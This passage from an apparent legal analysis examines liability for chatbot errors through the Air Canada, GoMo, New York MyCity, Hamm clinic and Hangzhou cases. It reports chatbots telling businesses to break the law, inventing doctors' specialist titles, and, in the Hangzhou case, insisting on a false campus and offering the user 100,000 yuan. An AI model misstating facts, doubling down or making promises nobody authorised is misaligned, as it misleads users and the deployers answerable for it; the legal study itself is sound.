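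On loss, Rivers accepted Moffatt's evidence that they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they had to pay full fare. Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares before booking and repeatedly asked for a refund afterwards, which supported this evidence.

### An award that is $20 too low

Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers compared the fare Moffatt paid with the bereavement fare. This fits the rule if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to request the reduced fare before flying. It fits less well with the evidence that Moffatt would not have flown at full price, because someone who would have stayed home has lost more than the difference between the two fares, though Moffatt claimed only that difference.

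The evidence for the reduced fare was weak, since it consisted only of Moffatt's account of the telephone call. But Air Canada knew its own fares and produced no other figure, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld evidence because it would not help its case. He accepted $380 as the fare before taxes and fixed charges, and added those for each flight.

A reader can repeat the calculation from the components in the decision. Where the tribunal gives a total for both flights, the last column shows that total.

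| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights, added correctly | Both flights in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | $695.00 | $681.00 | $1,376.00 | |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | $129.24 | |
| Sales tax | $37.86 | $97.26 | $135.12 | |
| **Total paid** | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Bereavement fare | $380.00 | $380.00 | $760.00 | |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | $129.24 | |
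| Sales tax | $22.11 | $58.13 | $80.24 | |
| **Total at bereavement fare** | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| **Overpayment** | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

Two addition errors in the decision each reduce the award by $10. Rivers gives the cost of both tickets as $1,630.36, but the two prices add up to $1,640.36. He also gives the cost of the outward flight at the bereavement fare as $474.23, but its three components add up to $464.23. The components appear to be right, because the sales tax comes to 5% on the outward flight and 13% on the return, for both the full and the reduced fares. On the tribunal's own figures, Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages.

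The first error also led Rivers to correct a figure that Moffatt had right. Moffatt had subtracted two $380 fares from the price of the tickets and got $880.36. Rivers replied that the actual difference was $870.36, which is true only if the tickets cost $1,630.36.

Air Canada had to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt claimed no other expenses and received nothing for the time spent on the dispute, which had lasted almost fifteen months since the first refund request. The process was still cheap by legal standards. Rivers decided the case on written submissions without a hearing, and the tribunal could accept evidence that an ordinary court might exclude.

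### How far the ruling reaches

A decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal settles one dispute and does not bind any other court. The order can be enforced like a court order once it is filed with the Provincial Court of British Columbia, but its reasoning does not become a precedent. In an email discussion among private-law scholars, Steve Hedley called the Air Canada ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. Low (2024) replied in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the ruling's central point "must be correct": a business may use whatever technology it likes to make statements, but should expect to be liable if they are false.

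Lawyers elsewhere treat the reasoning as persuasive. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, write that South African courts could plausibly follow it, although no reported case there has yet dealt with an AI chatbot. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German appeal court reached a result consistent with that reasoning in a case about a medical practice's chatbot.

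The outcome might also have been different if Air Canada had presented its case better. The airline relied on terms in its Domestic Tariff, the contract that governs its flights within Canada, but did not give the tribunal the relevant text. Rivers held that a company used to litigation should know it has to produce a contract it wants to rely on. Low wondered whether the missing terms included an entire agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms and excludes earlier statements, and whether Canadian law would enforce such a clause against a consumer. The decision leaves both questions open. Sookman adds that the airline apparently did not rely on any website terms disclaiming liability for the chatbot's answers. The case is therefore little evidence of how strong a proven contractual defence would be.

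It is also unclear whether the case involved a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot gave its reply nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to an article published by the Canadian Bar Association and cited by Sookman, the airline had not built the chatbot with AI. If so, a person probably wrote the false sentence, or failed to update it when the policy changed, and the case involved no hallucination.

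Courts held businesses responsible for conventional software long before then. Sookman cites a 1972 American appeal ruling that required an insurer to honour a policy renewal issued by its computer. The court reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers do not write its replies and cannot predict each one. The reasoning in *Moffatt* rests on the company's decision to put the chatbot on its website, so it would apply however the software works. The finding of negligence could change, however, because a company with a well-tested model could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that an occasional false answer was unavoidable.

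### A 44-franc phone bill

Even a cheap tribunal costs too much for the smallest losses. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026), an article on liability for AI errors in Switzerland, opens with a father who asked the mobile phone company GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter left for a language course in France. GoMo's chatbot told him that her plan included up to three gigabytes of data there. She used much less than that but had a roaming bill of 44 francs when she came home.

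When the father complained, GoMo offered to waive the charge only if his daughter switched to a plan that cost five francs more. If the difference was monthly, as is usual for phone plans, the family would have lost money on the offer after nine months. The dispute lasted weeks, and GoMo's parent company, Salt, agreed to refund the bill only after "Espresso", a consumer programme of the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, took up the case. The chatbot had confused two pieces of information.

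As in Moffatt, a company's own chatbot misstated its prices or conditions, a customer relied on the answer, and the company refused an unconditional refund. But Moffatt's tribunal fee alone would have been more than the whole roaming bill, so a similar procedure would have made little sense for the Swiss family unless they were sure of recovering the fee. Publicity was cheaper and it worked, but it depends on a journalist finding the story interesting, and it creates no rule for the next customer. A company that expects most people to give up when only 44 francs are at stake saves money by refusing everyone at first and refunding only the few who reach a broadcaster.

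### New York City's advice to break the law

A user who relies on a government chatbot's misstatement of the law may lose more than a refund. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help people start and run businesses. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the consulting firm Nuvalence worked on it with the city's Department of Small Business Services. The city advertised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines.

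Reporters at The Markup, a non-profit news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot about five months later. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI*, first published in March 2024, describes how it answered ordinary questions about housing, work and consumer law. The errors included the following:

| What the chatbot said | The actual rule |
|---|---|
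| Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers | Refusing them is illegal, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| A restaurant may refuse cash | A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept it |
| An employer may take workers' tips | It may not, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| A landlord may lock a tenant out | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
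| There is no limit on residential rents | Many flats are rent-stabilised |
| A funeral home may conceal its prices | Federal rules forbid it |

The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, pointed out that the city's own website said this kind of discrimination had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. Days after the first report, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) described further errors. The chatbot suggested that an employer could dismiss a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten as long as it told the customers.

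These tests do not give an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions and did not publish a representative sample. A city spokesperson said that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, which may also be true. But the chatbot gave ten wrong answers out of ten to a basic question about housing law, which is enough to show that the city had not properly tested it on the subjects it was recommended for. Los Angeles had been more cautious. Its chief information officer told the Associated Press that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models.

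### Disclaimers and the end of MyCity

From the start, a small note on the MyCity page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The same page said the chatbot was trained to provide "official NYC Business information". The page advised users to check answers against the links the chatbot supplied, but many answers had no links.

After the reports, the city labelled the chatbot a beta product and told visitors to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city later made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it.

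A disclaimer of this kind leaves users to do the checking that Rivers said Air Canada's customers did not have to do. It might have helped the airline, because a clear warning makes it less reasonable to rely on a statement. But a shopkeeper who has to check every answer against 2,000 web pages gains little from the chatbot, and one who knows employment law well enough to easily recognise a false answer has little need to ask.

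Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, saying that this was how new technology develops. Letting the public find the faults saved the city the work of finding them before launch, but moved the risk to users. It also left users responsible for noticing errors, which the page asked them to report through a feedback form. At least one business owner noticed errors and told the head of a trade association for restaurants and bars. Others may have followed the advice without knowing it was wrong, but The Markup could not establish whether anyone had.

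Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project for a different reason. In January 2026 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the earlier coverage. Mamdani put the cost at around half a million dollars, but building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first report, the city had taken the chatbot down, with a notice that the beta test had ended.

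Journalists therefore did bring about a consequence, but it came slowly and gave nothing to anyone who had received a false answer. The city would probably have struggled to find those people. It stated on its page that it would review questions to improve the answers but otherwise delete the data within 30 days, so a business fined months later would have needed its own screenshot to prove what the chatbot had told it.

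*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the state comptroller found in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how government should use AI. Two months later, the city proposed rules for companies' customer-service chatbots. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rules would cover repeated incorrect answers.

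### Whether official advice is a defence

New York City could fine a business owner who refused cash on the advice of its own MyCity chatbot. It seems unfair for a government to punish someone for believing it, and American law recognises this in some criminal cases. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions. The commission had told them they had a right to remain silent, but Ohio law gave them no such right.

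New York's Penal Law contains a narrow version of this defence. Under section 15.20, a mistake about the law excuses a crime only if it rests on an official statement of the law. The statement may be a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or permission, or an interpretation officially issued by a public servant or agency responsible for administering, enforcing or interpreting that law.

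A MyCity reply would probably not qualify. The city attributed the chatbot's information to the Department of Small Business Services, which advises businesses but does not enforce the laws on tips or housing discrimination. No official had approved the individual reply. A defendant could have cited the city's promise of "official" information, but that argument weakened once the page warned against using the replies as legal advice.

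Many of the fines businesses face are civil penalties, which section 15.20 does not cover. Against these penalties, the owner would have to rely on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from going back on a statement after someone has acted on it. New York courts rarely apply it to governments. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer had begun building a tower under a city permit that wrongly allowed twelve storeys too many. The state's highest court let the city revoke that part of the permit and held that the developer could have discovered the mistake with reasonable diligence.

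This is close to the opposite of the rule in *Moffatt*, where the airline's customer did not have to check one page against another. Someone dealing with the city is expected to check its statements against the law. An official or judge might still reduce a fine out of sympathy for an owner who followed the chatbot's advice, but the owner could not count on it.

Suing the city for compensation would also be difficult. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), the same court held that a city is not liable for carelessness in decisions that involve discretion. For other acts, it is liable only if it has breached a special duty to the claimant, beyond its duty to the public. A chatbot open to every visitor is unlikely to create such a duty.

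Air Canada lost its case a month before the first report on MyCity's errors became public. At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the dispute and said, "That can't happen to government," meaning that the city must not lose the public's trust. His remark is also roughly accurate about legal liability, though he did not mean it that way, because under New York law a person misled by the city has a much weaker claim than a person misled by an airline.

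Part of this difference is justified. Air Canada could honour its chatbot's statement at its own expense by refunding the fare. If New York had honoured the statement that landlords may refuse housing vouchers, it would have harmed tenants, who had never used the chatbot and whom the law was meant to protect. The same is true of workers whose employer kept their tips. If relying on the chatbot were a full defence for businesses, other people would lose their rights because of its errors.

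That reason does not justify letting the city collect a fine. The city could make the business repay the tips or accept the tenant, but waive the fine for the period in which the owner relied on the city's advice. The workers and tenants would keep their rights, and the city would bear at least part of the cost of its error.

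## The German clinic whose chatbot invented medical titles

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered a beauty clinic to stop describing two of its doctors as medical specialists, after its chatbot had falsely done so. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice association for North Rhine-Westphalia, brought the case and has published the judgment. Unlike the passenger in *Moffatt*, the association had not lost money by believing the chatbot, and it did not have to find anyone who had.

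The clinic, Aesthetify GmbH, offers laser treatments and injections of Botox and hyaluronic acid. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". DLA Piper notes that they also star in their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt* (specialist), a doctor who has completed officially recognised further training in a field and passed an exam in it.

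### Three questions and a warning letter

On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the clinic's website answered three questions about the directors. The judgment does not identify who asked them.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Yes, and they have the necessary knowledge and experience | Neither has completed that training |
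| Which specialist title do the two have? | Both are specialists in aesthetic medicine | No such title exists |
| Are Rick and Nick specialists? | Yes, in aesthetic treatments | No such title exists |

Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

The clinic's web pages had never called the directors specialists but had at some point advertised other doctors there as specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have drawn on those pages and attached the titles to the two best-known names, though the court did not establish the cause.

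A week later the association sent the clinic a warning letter. It demanded €260 for the cost of the letter and a signed promise not to repeat the statements, with a penalty for any breach. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the prompt changed to tell the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and had a filter added to remove the word from its replies. On 23 April the clinic admitted that the answers were false and called them a "regrettable technical oversight", but it neither signed nor paid. The association repeated its demand in May and then sued.

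By then the chatbot had stopped giving the false answers, so the lawsuit was about whether the clinic had to promise not to repeat them. German competition law presumes that a business that has broken the rules once will do so again, and usually only a promise with a penalty attached removes that presumption. The presumption applied even though the clinic had corrected the error within two weeks of the letter, far faster than New York City dealt with MyCity. The clinic's admission of error did not oblige it to keep the filter, which it could have removed the next day without consequences.

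### The clinic's defences

The Unfair Competition Act forbids misleading commercial conduct that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. The clinic accepted that the chatbot's answers were false but denied that they were its own conduct or that they could have influenced anyone.

The clinic's main argument was that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's replies, because it worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and nobody controlled each reply. The court answered that a business can act through software. It relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated documents from an automatic contract generator as the work of the company offering it. No human approved each contract, but the company had decided to offer the generator. Similarly, the clinic and its contractor had decided to put this chatbot,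 with these settings, on the website.

The court acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. The generator assembled contracts from passages that people had written in advance, so its operator could have read every passage before a customer did. The clinic could not have done that with a chatbot that composes new sentences. The court found it enough that both systems handled each request without human involvement and drew on material their operators had supplied. This reasoning supports treating the replies as the clinic's own, but does little to show whether the clinic could have caught the error.

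The clinic also argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had produced the answers. The court accepted that outsiders cannot follow how the chatbot arrives at a reply, but held that this made no legal difference. This matters for later claimants, because only the clinic and its contractor could have investigated the cause. The German association did not have to prove carelessness, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* had to infer it from the airline's silence about its chatbot.

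The clinic then claimed that its vendor, Curia Consulting GmbH, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own website texts and answers to common questions. These were stored in a vector database, which lets software find passages similar in meaning to a question. Since none of the texts contained the false titles, the clinic argued, even a careful business would have had no reason to expect such answers. The association replied that it could not know whether this was true, and the court did not need to find out. Under section 8(2) of the Act, a business is responsible for breaches by its employees and contractors, so hiring a vendor did not relieve the clinic of responsibility.

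The clinic was liable even though the chatbot's source texts were correct. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel summarises the ruling as placing the risk of hallucination on whoever runs a chatbot on their site. The clinic had invoked rules under which a business is liable only if it fails to take reasonable precautions. The court explained that those rules cover breaches by third parties, such as sellers on an online marketplace. A chatbot is not a third party, so the breach was the clinic's own.

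For similar reasons, the court did not apply a 2013 Federal Court decision that held a search engine's operator liable for autocomplete suggestions only if it had failed to check them. That case concerned personality rights and a form of liability for contributing to a harm that courts no longer apply in competition law. Sixteen days after the clinic ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, likewise treated a search engine's AI summaries as its operator's own content.

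Finally, the clinic argued that the answers could not have influenced patients, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would also read the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court found no basis for assuming that people generally distrust AI. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because they believe machines make fewer mistakes. It added that the clinic would hardly have used a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust the chatbot.

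The last point is persuasive, but the court offered no evidence for its view of what consumers believe. It did not discuss the profiles separately. They would have been a poor safeguard, because an accurate profile probably leaves the title out, and a patient would have to notice that it was missing.

### What the later fix proves

The court's main evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot was that, after the warning letter, the clinic had it changed without difficulty so that it no longer gave the false answers. According to the court, this proved that the clinic could limit what the chatbot told customers, even if it did not supervise each reply. *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by the German law firm Härting, describes the test as requiring the business both to be responsible for the tool and to be able to exert enough influence over it.

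This is a practical answer to Matthias's argument that nobody controls a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. The clinic could not predict the chatbot's exact sentence, but it could stop the chatbot from discussing specialist titles. It is easier to prove that a business controls which subjects its chatbot discusses than that it controls each sentence, and a business that has already exercised that control can hardly deny having it.

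The same evidence is weaker proof that the clinic should have acted earlier, because blocking a false answer is easy once someone has reported it. Before launch, the clinic would have had to anticipate the question, and a filter for one word would not stop the chatbot from inventing a success rate or giving a false price. Härting makes this objection, arguing that a business can hardly foresee every reply and so may learn of a breach only when the faulty answer appears.

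The court added that the clinic would have lost even if the rules on reasonable precautions had applied. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, especially after years of news reports about botched operations. The clinic knew this, because it had advertised the titles of its other doctors, which it first denied and admitted only eight days before the judgment. Health care businesses must also meet stricter standards than others. A careful clinic or vendor would therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. Since the fix was easy in April 2025, the clinic could reasonably have made it before launch.

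This reasoning is convincing for a predictable question on an important subject, but it would not cover every hallucination. The three questions in this case were not slanted, and the court left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted one. Someone who pushes a chatbot for an hour until it gives the doctors a false title might therefore not win a similar case.

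Using a repair as evidence against the business that made it could discourage repairs. For this reason, American federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, although they may admit them to prove control if the defendant disputes it. The risk seems small in Hamm's version of the argument, because a clinic that did not correct its chatbot after a warning would have given the association further breaches to sue over, and a court could have inferred control from the system prompt alone.

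The repair, a filter that removes the word "Facharzt" from every reply, also stopped the chatbot from identifying the doctors who really are specialists. Patients then had to find that information elsewhere on the website.

### An order without compensation

The association could sue because German law lets registered consumer associations act against breaches of consumer protection rules in the general interest. It had to show only that the answers were likely to mislead an average patient and affect a decision, without getting a customer's permission or proving that a customer had suffered a loss. Such cases begin at a higher regional court, which normally hears appeals, so the Hamm court was the first to examine the facts.

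A patient might never learn that the title was false, and one who did might have no screenshot and little to gain from suing. The association can ask a chatbot test questions and keep the replies, and it can sue even when each person's loss is too small to justify a case. But it still has to ask the right question, and an association can test only a small share of the chatbots in use.

The court prohibited the clinic from using any of the three false descriptions. Each culpable breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 for the clinic or detention of up to six months for its directors, with a limit of two years for repeated breaches. These penalties apply only to future conduct, and the clinic has not had to pay a fine under this judgment. Any fine would go to the state. The clinic was liable for the original answers without proof of carelessness, but a court can fine it for new ones only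 if it was at fault. A hallucination that got past careful safeguards might therefore go unpunished.

The clinic also had to pay the costs of the case and €260 for the warning letter, with interest. The €260 appears to be a flat fee for sending a letter and was not an estimate of harm. Another court awarded the same sum in an unrelated case, also published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, about the telecoms company 1&1's terms for heavy users.

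No patient received compensation, and the association had not asked for any. The judgment doesn't mention any patient who had booked a treatment because of the chatbot. The Hamm order protects future customers and leaves past ones to bring their own claims, the reverse of the GoMo refund that Bilanz described.

Those claims would be possible but difficult. Since 2022 the Unfair Competition Act has allowed consumers to seek damages when a careless breach leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The court's view that the clinic should have expected the question would help a patient prove carelessness. The patient would still have to prove what the chatbot had said, that the title had influenced the booking, and that the booking had caused a loss, though there might be no loss if the treatment went well.

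Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach the same result under Switzerland's own unfair competition law, and advises companies to select AI tools carefully, organise their use and monitor their output. DLA Piper sees the Hamm and Air Canada cases as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. Strict liability describes the Hamm order better than *Moffatt*, the Air Canada case, where liability depended on carelessness. It also describes orders to stop better than claims for damages, since the Hamm court did not decide whether a careful clinic would have to compensate a patient.

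### Who bears the loss in the end

The judgment decides who is responsible to the public, but not whether the clinic can recover its costs from Curia Consulting. That would depend mainly on their contract, which the judgment does not describe. Under the German Civil Code, a client can claim damages from a contractor that breaches its duties, unless the contractor shows that it was not at fault. The clinic could argue that a competent vendor knows that language models can generate answers with no factual basis, and should have limited the chatbot to facts in the database or tested it with obvious questions about the doctors.

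The vendor would have good defenses. The clinic knew that its directors were not specialists and that patients cared about such titles, and perhaps never told the vendor to guard against false answers about them. The Hamm court said the risk should have been obvious to the clinic or its contractor, but did not divide responsibility between them. If the clinic sued the vendor, a court could reduce the damages to reflect the clinic's share of responsibility. If the contract capped the vendor's liability, the clinic might recover even less.

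The clinic could have avoided the lawsuit by signing the promise and paying €260 in April 2025. Because the clinic chose to fight, the vendor could also argue that it did not cause the resulting court costs and lawyers' fees and should not have to pay them. That would leave the €260 and the cost of the repair, which would hardly justify a separate lawsuit. The clinic might have more to recover if patients began to claim damages.

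A German defendant that plans to claim against a supplier can formally notify the supplier of the lawsuit, which generally prevents the supplier from disputing that court's findings later. If the clinic did not notify Curia Consulting, the two could argue again about how the chatbot worked and why it failed. A deployer that hopes to recover a loss from its vendor therefore needs to give notice while the customer's or association's case is still running, and to have records of what it asked the vendor to build.

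Recovering money from the model provider would be harder still. The judgment does not name the provider or the model. The vendor would have to show that the provider had promised more than it delivered, even though it was widely known by 2025 that language models tend to state false things. The provider knew nothing about the two doctors. The repair also weakens the vendor's case, because a prompt instruction and a filter solved the problem without any change to the model. The same evidence that showed the clinic's control suggests that the clinic and its vendor were better placed than the provider to prevent this error.

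The clinic therefore probably bears the loss, alone or with its vendor. That gives clinics a reason to test their chatbots and demand better ones. The loss affects the model provider only indirectly, if enough customers choose a competing model that guesses less.

### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Hamm court allowed the clinic to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, explains that the outcome depended on new legal questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false information. CMS listed the judgment in June 2026 as not yet final. DLA Piper described the case that month as "on appeal", but permission to appeal does not prove that the clinic filed one. The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026),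 an article on liability risks for insurance intermediaries, still relied on the Hamm judgment. Meanwhile, the association can enforce each of the three prohibitions by providing €10,000 in security for that prohibition.

The same parties have taken this route before. In August 2024 the Hamm court banned the clinic from advertising cosmetic procedures with before-and-after pictures. The clinic appealed with the court's permission and lost on 31 July 2025, according to the Federal Court's judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025), a press release from the association's lawyers, reports that the ban covers injections that reshape the nose or chin. The appeal over the pictures took eleven months. At a similar pace, a decision on the chatbot would come in about April 2027. Even that might not end the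 dispute. In June 2026 the German Medical Association, the Bundesärztekammer (2026), was still giving its opinion on a constitutional complaint against the rulings on the pictures.

If the Federal Court hears the case, the order against the clinic is probably more likely to survive than the principle that every chatbot reply is the company's own conduct. The court could reject that principle and still uphold the order, because the Hamm court also found that the clinic should have prevented these answers. German companies would then be responsible for the errors they should have foreseen, and consumer associations would have to argue about precautions that only the company and its vendor can fully document.

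## The Chinese chatbot that promised its user compensation

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, dismissed a claim against a company whose chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan (about $14,400). The company had developed the language model itself and offered the chatbot directly to the public, rather than through a business such as an airline or clinic, so the court had to decide what a model provider owes the people who use its chatbot.

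### A wrong campus and an offer of money

Song and Wu (2026) set out the facts and the court's reasons in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first lawsuit over a generative AI hallucination"). On 29 June 2025 the user, a Mr Liang, asked the chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. Liang then gave it admissions information from the university's website, and the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

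The user claimed 9,999 yuan, about a tenth of the sum the chatbot had promised him. City News Service, a Shanghai news site, reports that he had been asking about a sibling's application. As in the WildChat conversations, the user found the error and supplied the evidence. The offer of money is an extreme case of what Erdal calls performative accountability, because the chatbot could not pay and nobody at the company had agreed to.

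### Why the promise bound nobody

The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a binding promise itself. It then considered whether the promise was the company's, and gave four reasons why it was not:

1. Without legal personality, the chatbot could not be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate an offer of compensation.
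3. Social expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to trust a randomly generated promise.
4. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The first reason, that a chatbot is not a legal person, does not by itself show that the company isn't bound by what the chatbot says. A ticket machine is not a legal person, but a railway is bound by the tickets it sells through one, because it set up the machine to sell them. The argument therefore depends on what the company used the chatbot for. Liang could hardly have believed that a company had authorised its general-purpose chatbot to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a shop that uses a chatbot to quote prices or explain refunds, since the shop has chosen to communicate its terms that way.

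Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions a chatbot that offered a security guard a 100,000-yuan contract with its company for the guard's poetry and proposed a date to sign it. This offer was more believable than the one made to Liang, because companies do buy writing. But nobody at the company had decided to buy the poems, and the deal never happened.

### Why the court rejected strict liability

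Liang also argued that the false answer had misled and harmed him. Chinese manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, but the court relied on China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services to classify the chatbot as a service. It therefore applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

The court gave four reasons for this choice. A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use that inspectors could test its quality against. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the answers. Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry. In a comment published with Song and Wu's article, the head of the court's cross-border trade division warned of a "chilling effect" while the technology is young, and preferred to let courts adjust the standard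 of care as the technology develops.

The argument about control is a weak objection to strict liability, which exists partly to cover defects that a careful manufacturer could not have prevented. It better supports the view that the provider was not careless. The argument about quality is a stronger objection, because one false answer does not show that a chatbot is less reliable than it should be, whereas a kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is plainly defective.

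The court's fear for the industry is harder to assess, because the cost of strict liability would depend on how many users could prove a loss. Liang could not, so he would have lost under strict liability too. The concern is nevertheless common in China. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentary in the newspaper Workers' Daily expressing fear that frequent penalties for hallucinations would stifle innovation. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that courts had respected the "margin for error" in innovation.

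On 7 September the Supreme People's Court made ordinary fault-based liability the general rule for harm caused by AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's document creates no new law but guides judges nationwide. Judges are to consider the system's autonomy, transparency and risks, the precautions taken, and how far each party could foresee and control those risks. The European Union, by contrast, has extended strict product liability to software.

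### Warnings and safeguards

The Hangzhou court distinguished between illegal content and inaccurate content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, explains that a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates content the law forbids, but only has to take reasonable care to keep its answers accurate. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court thought it technically unrealistic to check every answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

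Reasonable care includes a prominent notice that the answers are AI-generated and may be wrong. When a user asks for professional advice affecting personal safety or property, the provider must also give a clear warning at a suitable point. The provider must use the technical measures common in the industry, so that the chatbot is about as reliable as the market average. Services for health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

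The company had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the required state filing and security assessment. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. The court concluded that the company had not been careless.

Retrieval did not prevent the error, although the correct information was on the university's website. This failure does not prove that the provider was careless, just as an accident does not prove that a driver was. But judging providers by the market average sets a low standard if most chatbots are unreliable, and it gives them no legal reason to do better than their competitors.

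The notices are less convincing as a safeguard. They warned that any answer might be wrong, but the chatbot had backed this one with an offer of money. A user with doubts could have taken the offer as a sign that the answer was unusually reliable. The company could probably have made such offers rarer with little effort by stating the chatbot's limits in its prompt, as Tang and colleagues did.

### No proof of loss

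Liang said that because of the false answer he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money checking the answer and pursuing his claim. The court treated this as pure economic loss. A defendant who violates someone's property or personality rights may be acting unlawfully for that reason alone, but for pure economic loss the claimant has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care. The court's finding that the company had been careful was therefore enough to defeat the claim.

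Liang also produced no evidence that he had missed an application, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. That finding is plausible because he had challenged the answer and found the correct information himself.

The ruling leaves users in an awkward position. Those who check an answer, as the notices advise, usually find the error in time and can claim only the cost of checking. If they don't check, they may lose money, but the provider can reply that it warned them.

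### If the user had acted on the answer

If a student had believed the chatbot and paid a non-refundable deposit on a flat near the supposed campus, only some of the court's reasons would still count against the student.

| Finding in Liang's case | Effect on the student's claim |
|---|---|
| The promise binds nobody | Still true, but the student can claim the deposit without relying on a promise |
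| The chatbot is a service | Still true, so the student has to prove fault |
| There was no loss | No longer true, because the student has a receipt |
| The answer did not affect the decision | Probably no longer true, if the student saved the conversation and then paid for the flat |
| The warnings were adequate | Uncertain, because the court might not treat a question about a campus as one affecting property |
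| The technical measures were adequate | Probably still true, unless the student can show that the provider lagged behind its competitors |

The student could prove the loss and its cause but would probably still lose on fault. The provider holds most of the evidence about fault. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings to prepare for litigation. The Hangzhou company won with evidence about its safeguards, much like the evidence Sookman thought Air Canada could have used.

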